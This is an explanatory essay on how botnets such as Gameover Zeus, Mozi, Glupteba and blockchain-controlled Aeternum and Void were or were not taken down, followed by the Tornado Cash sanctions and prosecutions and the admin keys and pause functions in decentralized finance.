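The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, better known as Gameover Zeus, stole banking passwords, and its operators could send instructions through any infected computer. The law firm Hunton cites researchers' estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers in 2014, about a quarter of them in the United States. The November 2012 count of 140,000 identifiers was much lower, but it covered only one day and missed computers that were switched off, and the botnet may have grown by 2014.

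In late May 2014 the US government began court-authorized measures against Gameover Zeus. A federal judge in Pennsylvania granted a temporary restraining order, according to CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker*. eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* reported that court orders also allowed the Justice Department to redirect traffic from infected computers to clean servers that could send victims removal instructions. Microsoft analyzed the peer-to-peer network and developed a cleaning tool. In a later speech, a Justice Department official credited police and companies in ten countries with taking control of the botnet.

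No member of that coalition could have done this alone, so by the smallest-number test Gameover Zeus was much harder to disconnect than PlugX. Brett Stone-Gross, one of Rossow's co-authors, warned at the time that its operators could build another botnet from scratch. The Justice Department official later described Gameover Zeus as neutralized, although Bogachev, whom prosecutors had charged as its administrator, was still free.

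The Gameover Zeus takedown cut the operators off from the infected machines, but many of those machines remained infected. Asghari and colleagues still found Gameover Zeus in sinkhole logs in late 2014, months after the takedown.

### Mozi and the right key

Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, digital cameras and similar devices. It appeared in 2019 and infected more than 1.5 million of them, according to The Record, often by trying default or weak passwords. In 2020, IBM researchers attributed almost 90 percent of the traffic they observed from such devices to Mozi, as SC Media's *Mozi botnet goes dark under mysterious circumstances* recounts.

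Mozi kept infecting thousands of devices a day after Chinese authorities arrested its creators in 2021. Its activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. In September, the security company ESET traced the collapse to an update that somebody had sent to the infected devices. The update replaced Mozi with a stripped-down version of itself.

ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* explains why the company thinks this was deliberate. The update was signed with the correct private key, closely resembled Mozi's original source code, and reached one country a week before the other. ESET said the sender could have been the botnet's creators or Chinese police, who may have enlisted or forced the creators to help. The signature shows that the sender could use the key but doesn't identify the sender, and ESET left the question open.

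The new version removed most of Mozi's functions but left unwanted software on the devices. According to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, a small fraction of the bots kept working. Even so, one keyholder did more damage to Mozi in about a week than the arrests had done in two years. Whoever held the key during those two years could have done this earlier.

A single party could shut down PlugX and Mozi, at least on machines that were online. PlugX had a fixed address and a removal command that needed no key, while Mozi accepted any update with the right signature. Gameover Zeus is a less clear case, because its operators kept their key and it had no single address. Outsiders had to use its openness to new peers and its backup domain names. A similar operation against Sality would have been more difficult because, although it had no such backup channel to block, its peer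 lists were harder to change. Some operators have since begun to publish instructions on public blockchains, in search of a channel that is harder to seize.

### Cleaning computers without consent

Remote cleanup changes computers whose owners haven't agreed to it and usually don't know about the infection. In 2013 Rossow and colleagues wrote that researchers considered it unethical to disinfect machines by exploiting flaws in the malware, because a mistake could damage the computers. They also called for a debate on how far authorities should be allowed to go.

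American courts have since approved several such operations. In 2021 the FBI used the same rule to seek warrants to act on computers infected with the Emotet malware and to remove hackers' programs from Microsoft Exchange email servers. Courts also authorized operations that disrupted a network of hundreds of routers in January 2024 and another botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices. The concern about precedent has therefore partly come true, since police now regularly use a power that once seemed exceptional.

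Commenters on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) disagreed about the operation. One wrote that the same operation would be criminal sabotage in Switzerland except in an emergency, and that malware active for years hardly counted as one. Another wanted internet providers to suspend service to customers with infected computers and ask them to call. A third replied that this would disconnect every device in the household and leave the malware in place.

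Another comment suggested that an infected computer implicitly consents to instructions by requesting them from the server. This argument is weak because the owner never chose to run the program that sends the requests. It would also excuse the hackers, who sent their commands in response to the same kind of request.

The better defense of removing botnets from outside is that the alternatives don't work well. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organization, works with Sekoia to tell network owners about PlugX infections, as Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes. But similar notices did little to speed up Conficker's cleanup. Leaving PlugX alone was also risky, because anyone who acquired the address it contacted, or could intercept traffic to it, could have run commands on the infected computers.

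The PlugX operation had safeguards that answer some of the objections. A judge approved it, and the FBI used a command already built into the malware instead of exploiting a flaw or installing its own program. This makes it a fairly narrow precedent. An operation that installed new software or changed a computer's settings would need a stronger justification, because it could break things that the malware had not affected.

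The delay in telling owners is harder to defend. The FBI asked the court to postpone notice until 11 January 2025 because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. But Sekoia had publicly described its takeover of the server in April 2024, and the Paris prosecutor had announced the French cleanup in July, a month before the first American warrant. During the delay, owners had no chance to find out what the hackers had stolen or to check their USB drives. The FBI planned to notify them through their internet providers, which works only if a provider can still tell which customer was using an IP address months earlier.

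Asking each government for permission kept one state from deciding for everyone, but it also left most of the botnet in place, because the countries with the most infections did not ask for the cleanup. An infected drive can also reinfect a cleaned computer. As with Conficker's domain names, someone trustworthy will have to keep control of the address bought for $7.

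## Botnets that take orders from a public blockchain

Conficker's operators depended on domain names and PlugX's on a single internet address, both of which defenders could take over. Some operators now avoid this by storing their instructions on a public blockchain. Infected machines regularly look up a particular account or smart contract, usually through an RPC provider or a similar service, and act on the latest entry. Defenders have no domain name to block or server to seize for this channel. Nobody can delete the record either, because computers across the network hold copies.

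Some botnet operators put their commands on the blockchain. Others publish only the address of an ordinary server, which sends the machines their commands. If defenders take that server down, the operator publishes the address of a new one.

### Glupteba's backup on Bitcoin

Glupteba steals passwords, mines cryptocurrency on infected computers and rents them out as relays for other people's traffic. Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* estimated in December 2021 that the malware had infected about one million Windows devices. The infected machines normally took their orders from web servers. If those didn't respond, Glupteba looked up the latest transaction from certain Bitcoin addresses and decrypted a replacement domain name hidden in it.

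That month, according to its *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, Google worked with Cloudflare and several hosting companies to take down the botnet's control servers and put warning pages in front of its domains. Google had already removed about 63 million Google Docs files that were spreading the malware and closed more than a thousand accounts. It also filed a lawsuit in New York against two men it believed were running Glupteba from Russia. Google said only that the operators should have lost control of the botnet "for now", and expected them to try to regain it through Bitcoin.

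The security company Nozomi Networks (2022) reconstructed what the operators did next. It collected more than 1,500 samples of the malware, extracted the decryption keys and searched the entire Bitcoin blockchain for hidden domain names. It sorted the results into four campaigns.

| Campaign | Bitcoin addresses | First transaction | Latest transaction |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 June 2019 | 13 May 2020 |
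| 2 | 2 | 8 April 2020 | 19 October 2021 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 October 2021 | 29 December 2021 |
| 4 | 17 | 31 May 2022 | 8 November 2022 |

The operators were still using Bitcoin at the end of December 2021, so Google hadn't cut off their backup channel. But they then stopped for five months. Nozomi Networks believes that Google's action caused the third campaign's abrupt end, and that the operators spent about six months building the next one from scratch.

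Glupteba's backup channel, the domain names stored on Bitcoin, probably helped the operators protect their new network more than it helped them recover the old one, and they still had to infect computers all over again. Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026), a report on a newer botnet, gives the usual account, that Glupteba recovered because nobody could erase those domain names. But the fourth campaign used new Bitcoin addresses, and machines infected earlier would have kept checking the old ones unless the operators had updated them first.

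The size of the new network is also uncertain. In November 2022, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported that the number of infected hosts had fallen by 78 percent over the previous year. Qrator Labs calls this the initial effect of the disruption, but Google's figure covers almost a year and includes the first months of the fourth campaign. Nozomi Networks, by contrast, describes that campaign as much larger than the previous one.

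Both could be right, because they measured different things. Google counted infected hosts, although it didn't explain how. Nozomi Networks looked at Bitcoin addresses, malware samples and control servers on Tor, a network that hides servers' locations. The number of Tor servers had grown tenfold, but an operator can add servers and addresses without infecting more computers. Google also acknowledged that Glupteba's operators had resumed work on some non-Google platforms and on internet-connected devices, which its count may not have fully covered.

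Glupteba survived. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a widespread campaign that began in December 2022 and continued into 2023, with victims in countries including Brazil, Greece and Ukraine.

### Aeternum and Void

In December 2025, a seller called LenAI began advertising Aeternum on criminal forums. Aeternum is a *loader*, malware that mainly installs other malware. LenAI offered a botnet that took all its commands from smart contracts on Polygon, whereas Glupteba used a blockchain only when its servers failed. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against botnet attacks, described Aeternum in February 2026 and called its control infrastructure "effectively permanent".

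Botnets used smart contracts before Aeternum. APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024) described one that used them on a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Qrator Labs, Aeternum was new because criminals could buy it ready-made.

Qrator Labs based its account on the seller's documentation and screenshots. LenAI claimed that every infected machine online would receive a new command within two to three minutes. The screenshots showed 13 smart contracts with different functions, but they were not evidence that anyone had used the product to infect many computers.

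Unit 42's *The Permanent Threat*, published in August 2026, provided better evidence by analyzing three malware samples linked to Aeternum. One was the loader itself, which did fetch encrypted commands from 22 contracts on Polygon. It then downloaded files from the code-hosting site GitHub and sent information about the infected computer to its operators through the messaging service Telegram. Another sample read a contract to find a link to the text-sharing site Pastebin, where it got settings for a cryptocurrency miner, and it sent stolen data to an ordinary server. The third was a Python program that used Polygon to find new control domains if defenders took down the old ones, much as Glupteba had used Bitcoin.

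These samples contradict Qrator Labs' claim that Aeternum has no traditional servers "in the loop". The loader took its commands from the blockchain, but the malware still relied on ordinary services to do most of what its operators wanted.

The number of computers Aeternum has infected is unknown. Palo Alto Networks had recorded more than 29,000 detections by 4 June 2026, but as with the antivirus figures for Conficker, a detection doesn't necessarily mean an infection. Unit 42 concluded from similarities in the contracts' code that a single group was behind all three samples. However, LenAI was selling the source code and a control panel that creates the contracts, so separate customers could have produced very similar ones.

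Void, the other commercial product, appeared in March 2026 from a different seller. According to Qrator Labs' *Void Botnet uses Ethereum smart contracts for seizure-resistant C2* (May 2026), the operator can send commands through Ethereum, which the seller said takes three to five minutes, or directly from a web panel in under 30 seconds. An entry in the smart contract switches the infected machines between the two. A buyer who wants the faster method therefore has to use a server that defenders could seize, although the blockchain channel would remain as a fallback.

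There is less evidence for Void than for Aeternum. The seller's screenshots showed 23 registered machines, 17 of them online. Qrator Labs saw live sessions open on machines in the seller's demonstration environment, so at least part of the product seems to have worked, but we can learn little from this about whether anyone has built a large botnet with it. Qrator Labs found no connection between the two sellers and took it as a sign that the method was spreading that both products appeared within weeks of each other.

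### What infected machines still need

The record on the blockchain may well be permanent, but most infected computers don't store a copy of the blockchain, so they have to read it through an outside service. Glupteba usually read Bitcoin transactions through two public lookup services. Aeternum uses RPC providers, which can see what contract a computer is requesting and can refuse the request.

*DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a North Korean hacking group kept malicious code on public blockchains. In a passage quoted by The Record, Google's researchers observed that this group and a criminal one were using "permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains". SecurityBrief UK reports that some of those services' providers restricted the attackers' access and that others sometimes didn't respond.

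A provider's refusal has little effect if the malware can switch to another. Qrator Labs reports that Aeternum can use more than 50 RPC endpoints, the addresses at which providers accept requests. By the smallest-number test, blocking the channel this way would require every company behind those endpoints to act, though there may be far fewer than 50 companies, since one can run several endpoints.

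An organization can protect its own computers without waiting for the providers. Nozomi Networks recommends blocking blockchain lookup sites on networks where Glupteba might be present. This prevents only the machines on those networks from finding new control domains. Blocking is harder on networks whose users need blockchains for legitimate purposes because, as Google notes, the malicious traffic can blend in with theirs.

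On a chain like Polygon, a few of the largest validators could together refuse new transactions from the operator's account. They can't erase old entries, so infected machines could still read the last instruction, but the operator couldn't replace it. There is no public sign that validators have tried this against a botnet.

The websites that deliver further malware are easier to act against. GitHub can remove a file, Telegram can close an account, and a hosting company can disconnect a server. Any of these steps can break an attack even though the command remains on the blockchain, because the infected machines follow its link and find nothing. The operator can then publish a new link, so defenders have to keep finding and removing the replacements.

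The openness of the blockchain helps defenders. Aeternum's encryption is so weak that Unit 42 could decrypt a command using only the command and the address of its contract, both of which are public. Defenders can therefore watch a known contract and learn where the malware will go next as soon as the operator updates it. Because the operator's instructions can't be deleted, they also remain as evidence for years, which is how Nozomi Networks could trace Glupteba back to 2019.

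The operator also needs infected computers. Qrator Labs points out that an operator who lost every machine could infect new ones and reuse the same contracts. The operator wouldn't have to rebuild the control channel, but would still have to spread the malware. WatchGuard found criminals using ErrTraffic, another LenAI product, to spread malware through compromised WordPress websites, which their owners can clean.

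### The Glassworm takedown

On 26 May 2026, eight days after Qrator Labs published its report on Void, security companies disrupted Glassworm, a botnet that had infected software developers' computers through poisoned tools and packages. According to SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted*, the botnet controlled those computers through the Solana blockchain, Google Calendar, the file-sharing network BitTorrent and rented servers.

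The operators used the first three channels mainly to direct machines to the rented servers. For example, they hid parts of the servers' addresses in the titles of calendar events. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* explains that if only one channel had been cut, the operators could have recovered through the others. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation therefore cut all four at the same time. CrowdStrike says that infected machines can no longer receive instructions or further malware.

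This is the clearest case so far of defenders disabling a botnet's blockchain channel, though the evidence comes from a company that took part. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that CrowdStrike wouldn't give further details about how it interfered with the BitTorrent channel. The lasting effect is harder to judge than the immediate one, because the operators' old entries remain on Solana and they can add new ones if they still have their keys. The entries could restore contact only if infected machines can still read them. Glupteba's operators took about six months to return, so a few quiet months would not prove that Glassworm is finished.

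Aeternum and Void don't seem to have faced anything comparable. Unit 42's August analysis describes how Palo Alto Networks detects and blocks Aeternum for its customers but reports no takedown. No public operation against Void appears to have followed its discovery.

### The operator's key

Smart contracts like Aeternum's are only partly immutable. Nobody can remove the program, but the wallet that controls the contract, and only that wallet, can replace the stored instruction. If the operator lost the wallet's key, they would lose control of the contract. If police seized the key, they could publish their own instruction. Void has a command that deletes the malware from infected machines, so whoever controls a Void botnet can order its removal.

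If a blockchain botnet's operator disappeared, its machines would keep reading the last entry for as long as they could reach the blockchain. If that entry named a domain, defenders would need to keep control of the domain, as with Conficker's domains.

Neither Aeternum nor Void has reached that stage, but LenAI, the seller, has tried to leave the business. According to The Hacker News (2026), LenAI offered the whole project to a single buyer, citing a lack of time to support it. Such a sale would transfer the source code and the right to resell it, but existing customers would keep control of their own contracts as long as they held the keys.

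According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the two men Google had sued over Glupteba offered to give the company the private keys to the botnet's Bitcoin addresses, which they said would help it shut the botnet down. In return they wanted $1 million each, $110,000 for their lawyer and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. They may not have been able to deliver, because they said they no longer had the keys and would get them from their former employer, and the judge found that they had tried to mislead the court. Google rejected the offer as extortionate and reported it to the police. Bitcoin had made Glupteba's backup channel very hard to remove, but whoever held the keys could have given it up at any time.

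## Tornado Cash: a smart contract nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling many people's deposits. It runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains. Unlike the operators of Glupteba and Aeternum, who could keep changing their instructions for as long as they held their keys, Tornado Cash's developers deliberately gave up the power to change its central contracts. When the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, nobody, including the developers, could turn those contracts off.

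### How the mixer worked

Every transfer on Ethereum is public, so anyone who connects an address with a person can see the other payments made from it. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court opinion on the sanctions, gives examples of people with lawful reasons to avoid this. One of them, Tyler Almeida, used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, also used Tornado Cash, to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

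*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes the mixing process. A user who wants to mix 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, first generates a random secret on their own computer. They then compute a *commitment* from it, a code that doesn't reveal the secret, and send this to the 1-ether pool with exactly 1 ether. The contract adds the commitment to a public list. Later, the user submits a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they know the secret behind an unspent commitment on the list without showing which one. The contract then pays 1 ether to an address the user chooses, usually a new one.

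The pools accept only fixed amounts (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether on Ethereum) because an unusual sum would be easy to match with its withdrawal. If $n$ deposits could be the source of a withdrawal, an observer with no other clues has a $1/n$ chance of picking the right one. Users often supply other clues, for example by withdrawing immediately or reusing an old address. Privacy still depends mainly on how many others are using the same pool, so it weakens as people leave.

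A new address has no ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and topping it up from the old address would publicly link the two. *Relayers* submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in return for a small cut. Willett explains that a relayer can refuse a withdrawal but can't steal it, because the contract sends the money only to the user's chosen account.

### Giving up control

A group of developers that included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. They could still update the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became immutable, meaning that nobody could alter them, remove them or regain control of them.

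The rest of Tornado Cash remained under somebody's control, as the table shows.

| Part | Who could change or withdraw it | Could people use the pools without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Whoever held the domain name and hosting | Yes, with other software |
| Public source code | The site that hosted it | Yes, the pools run from copies on the blockchain |
| Relayers | Each relayer | Yes, but often with less privacy |
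| Relayer registry and governance contracts | Voting holders of the TORN token | Yes |
| Pools | Nobody | No |

The developers introduced the TORN token after the pools became immutable. Most holders never locked their tokens in the governance contract. Those who did could vote on new projects and some optional features, but not on the pools, and they received fees that the registry collected from most relayed withdrawals. These fees became important in court because they were the clearest sign that anyone was making money from the mixer.

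### The sanctions of August 2022

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. The entry covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including at least 20 immutable ones. Three months later OFAC replaced the entry with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. People subject to US law could still work with the source code but were barred from using the pools. Anyone with money in the pools could apply for a license to withdraw it.

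Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, but that figure is probably close to the value of everything deposited, including lawful money. Transaction counts that Cristodaro and colleagues published imply that the Ethereum pools had received about 4.7 million ether by June 2025, which would be worth about $7 billion even at $1,500 each.

Companies between the users and the blockchain responded quickly. Major wallets disabled the Tornado Cash interface or showed warnings. RPC providers and some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks refused to pass on transactions for the pools. The study identifies these companies only by type. None of them could stop the contracts, but most people had used Tornado Cash through these services, and without them it became slower and less reliable, as well as legally risky.

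Use of Tornado Cash fell almost as sharply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as on Ethereum, even though those two chains have weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this was partly because the major wallets use the same compliance software on all three chains.

### Blocks that left transactions out

Most Ethereum validators don't choose the transactions in their own blocks. Specialized *builders* assemble the blocks and submit them to *relays*, which pass the most profitable block on to the validator. The *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) explains that the validator sees only a short header until it has signed a commitment to propose the block. A validator can therefore end up excluding Tornado Cash transactions without examining any itself, because its relay filters them out.

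At one point 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks complied with OFAC's list, according to the handbook. It attributes this to MEV-Boost, the marketplace through which validators sell block space to builders. Each relay in the marketplace set its own policy, so the handbook isn't quite right to call MEV-Boost itself compliant. A late-2022 survey of this market, also titled *SoK*, found that the relay run by Flashbots refused blocks with sanctioned transactions. Another company, bloXroute, offered a "Regulated" relay alongside others, including one for builders who wanted the highest profit.

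The filtering was also imperfect. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay, including those that promised to comply, had let some sanctioned transactions through. In November 2022, for example, Flashbots took two days to add new addresses from OFAC's list. Compliant relays still passed on a much smaller share of blocks containing sanctioned transactions than the others did.

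Even perfect filtering in 79 percent of blocks would only have delayed a transaction. If a share $c$ of blocks exclude it and the rest accept it, then on average it has to wait for

$$\frac{1}{1-c} = \frac{1}{1-0.79} \approx 4.8 \text{ blocks}$$

If 79 percent of blocks exclude a Tornado Cash transaction, its average wait is just under a minute, because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. The chance of waiting more than five minutes, or 25 blocks, is $0.79^{25}$, about 0.3 percent. For the average wait to reach a day, all but one block in 7,200 would have to exclude the transaction.

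To stop the transactions completely, a majority of validators would also have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained them. There is no sign that they tried. A validator that leaves a transaction out of its own block loses only the fee, but rejecting other validators' blocks would have set validators against each other and put the whole network at risk.

Censorship could be more effective on a chain with fewer independent builders. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) argues that the danger is greater on BNB Smart Chain, where only approved builders can offer blocks to validators. Its examples mostly concern builders favoring well-connected traders, but the same small group could also shut out a sanctioned program.

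### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Almeida and five other users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued Treasury. Treasury had based the sanctions mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the immutable pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them.

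A federal district court in Texas sided with Treasury on all three points. As the law firm BCLP explains in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property. The Supreme Court later held in another case that judges must interpret such laws for themselves. On 26 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the district court's decision on the question of property alone.

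Willett, writing for the three judges, began with the ordinary meaning of property as something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, and one of its most important parts is the right to exclude others. Nobody controlled the pools or could exclude anyone from them. The developers couldn't have kept the Lazarus Group out even if they had wanted to. Willett added that the sanctions didn't prevent North Korean hackers from retrieving their money.

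Treasury pointed out that OFAC's regulations had long defined property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". It described the pools as a standing offer to the public, because the developers had published and advertised the code for people to use, and said a user accepted the offer by making a deposit. The district court had compared this to a vending machine, which can make a sale unattended. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, while a contract with an immutable pool would have only one party. He also considered the pools a tool for providing a service, rather than a service themselves, because they involved no human effort.

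Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as a company profits from a patent. Willett answered that the fees came from the relayer registry, which could still be changed, and that Treasury hadn't shown that any foreign national had locked up tokens to receive them. This answer understates the connection between the registry and the pools, because without the pools there would have been no fees. But the court had the better argument on the narrow question of ownership, because profiting from something doesn't make it one's property, just as a hotel doesn't own the public beach that brings it guests.

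The opinion makes one technical mistake in saying that smart contracts don't require validators. A large enough group of validators could exclude people from the pools, but they still wouldn't own the pools, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the outcome.

The ruling covered only the immutable contracts, and the judges accepted that someone could own a contract its developers could still disconnect. They didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that Treasury could sanction or whether it had an interest in the pools. They acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving technology like this outside the sanctions law, but said only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Until it does, developers who worry about sanctions have a reason to give up control of their contracts, even though they then can't fix mistakes or respond to crime.

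Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It later acknowledged in a report to Congress that mixers can serve a legitimate need for financial privacy, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

### Prosecuting the developers

The criminal cases continued after the sanctions ended. Dutch authorities had arrested Pertsev in August 2022, days after the original listing. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, as Crypto Valley Journal reports in *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The judge considered Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals." On that view, giving up control of the pools is no defense, because building them was part of the developers' offense.

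US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged him with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The laundering charge concerned more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The sanctions charge was that he had kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of the licensing offense, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on the other two charges.

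Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three counts, including the one on which he had been convicted, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard arguments on 9 April 2026 but did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. After the hearing, Storm was free on $2 million bail.

Much of the April hearing was about what a developer does after releasing the code. Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested it could be. Prosecutors say Storm ran and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. His lawyers reply that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent, and that he was maintaining a legal business with many ordinary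 users, as Protos recounts in *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

The American case therefore depends less on the immutable pools, which Storm couldn't have switched off, than on the rest of the service, which he could have stopped working on. If the prosecutors' distinction holds, a developer who releases an immutable contract and walks away takes a much smaller legal risk than one who continues to run its website and earn fees from it. This is roughly the Justice Department's stated policy. After Storm's verdict, department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime and that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralized protocols that only automate transfers between users. Crypto Valley Journal sees a contradiction between this and the continued prosecution of Storm.

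The two sides also disagree about whether the trial belongs in New York. A program may run on thousands of machines around the world, but the people who maintain it still use banks, rent servers and cross borders, which can tie them to a particular place. Prosecutors pointed to investors in New York and to the Manhattan bank account of an Ethereum cloud service that Tornado Cash used. A similar question arose in the case of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction and found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to that city, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

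### Use of the pools after the sanctions

Cristodaro and colleagues measured how the sanctions affected use of the mixer by collecting every deposit and withdrawal in the official pools on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to 19 June 2025. They report that transactions on each chain fell by more than 90 percent within a month of the listing. Weekly counts then settled in the low hundreds on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and below one hundred on Polygon. The number of first-time users fell just as steeply. The largest pools emptied first, which also reduced anonymity for the remaining users.

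The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The study reports an average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, but counts only about 202,000 in all. Even if every one had come between January 2020 and August 2022, the average would have been about 1,500 a week, so the higher figure must describe a busy period. Compared with the longer-term average, the fall was probably closer to 80 percent.

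Activity on Tornado Cash dropped on three separate chains in the same week, so the sanctions almost certainly caused most of the decline. It is less clear what users did next, because the study excludes copies of Tornado Cash and has no data on private exchanges. Some may have mixed their money elsewhere. The study also doesn't compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that wasn't sanctioned.

It is less clear whether use recovered. The study's abstract describes a limited recovery after the delisting, but its detailed results show no rebound in weekly transactions or new users by June 2025. Three months may have been too short for confidence to return. Pertsev's conviction and Storm's approaching trial also gave people reasons to stay away, even after the delisting.

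The figures for the money in the pools don't fit together. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions, lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking after the delisting. That would leave well under 100,000 ether. But every deposit and withdrawal in a pool is the same size, so the balance can also be worked out from the study's own transaction counts:

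$$
\begin{aligned}
&0.1 \times (35{,}379 - 31{,}240) + 1 \times (66{,}211 - 63{,}267) \\
&\quad + 10 \times (60{,}073 - 58{,}542) + 100 \times (40{,}088 - 38{,}794) \approx 148{,}000 \text{ ether}
\end{aligned}
$$

Either the counts are incomplete or the pools had regained a lot of money by June 2025. If the money did return, the sanctions' effect on deposits was partly temporary, even though far fewer people were using the mixer.

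For two and a half years, the sanctions made Tornado Cash harder to reach, riskier to use and less private, and most of its users left, but the pools kept working. Someone who had deposited 1 ether in 2021 and kept the secret needed to withdraw it could still do so in 2025.

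## Admin keys, pause functions and freezes in decentralized finance

*Decentralized finance*, or DeFi, means lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts. Few DeFi developers have given up control as completely as Tornado Cash's did, although people often call these services unstoppable. Many services have an *admin key*, a cryptographic key that lets its holder change, pause or drain a smart contract. Even a service without one may depend on tokens that a company can freeze or on a blockchain that validators can halt.

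Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compiled 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them, which together cost $9.6 billion, and found that somebody had used such a power in 130 cases. They could verify who acted and how quickly in 52 cases. A small group of keyholders typically took about 30 minutes to contain an incident, an appointed council took 60 to 90 minutes, and a vote took days or weeks.

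| Off-switch | Who holds it | Usual speed | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract upgrade | Keyholders or voting token holders | Minutes to weeks | Everything the contract controls |
| Pause function | Keyholders or a council | Minutes to hours | One function or a whole service |
| Issuer freeze | The company behind a token | Minutes to hours | That token at chosen addresses |
| Validator freeze or halt | A large enough group of validators | Hours | Chosen addresses or a whole chain |
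| Fork | Most of a chain's users and operators | Weeks | Any balance or contract on the chain |

### Upgradeable contracts

A smart contract's code can't be changed after deployment, so developers who want to be able to correct mistakes split the program in two. As *Proxion* (2024) explains, users send transactions to a *proxy* contract, which stores the data but runs code from a separate *logic* contract. To upgrade the service, the admin points the proxy to a new logic contract. The proxy keeps its address and money, so users may not notice the change.

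An admin with this power can install code that shuts the software down by rejecting every transaction, or code that pays everyone's deposits to the admin.

An incident in November 2017 showed the danger of sharing code without a way to replace it. Hundreds of wallets from the software company Parity relied on a single library contract, and their owners had no way to switch to another. Nobody had claimed ownership of the library until a user did so, apparently by accident, and then triggered its self-destruct function. More than 500,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time, was stuck in wallets that no longer had the code to send it, and nobody could repair them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) lists ether locked in broken contracts as one reason developers began to want upgrades.

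*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up only 3 percent of 44 million contracts. However, that figure counts an abandoned experiment the same as a lending service with billions of dollars in deposits. It also leaves out pause and freeze functions in contracts that have no proxy.

Most admins never use their power to upgrade. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) traced the logic contracts of 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that only 583 proxies (1.8 percent) had ever switched to a new logic contract. An admin key still counts in the smallest-number test even if it has never been used.

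### Sharing a key among several people

If one ordinary account controls the upgrades of a service with thousands of users, *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) considers it a sign of bad governance. A common alternative is a *multisignature wallet*, or multisig, which acts only if at least $m$ of its $n$ keyholders sign. Any $m$ of them can then stop the service, and any

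$$n - m + 1$$

can prevent a stop by refusing to sign. With twelve keyholders and a threshold of nine, four can block any action. A higher threshold also means that a thief has to steal more keys, but it takes longer to gather the signatures in an emergency.

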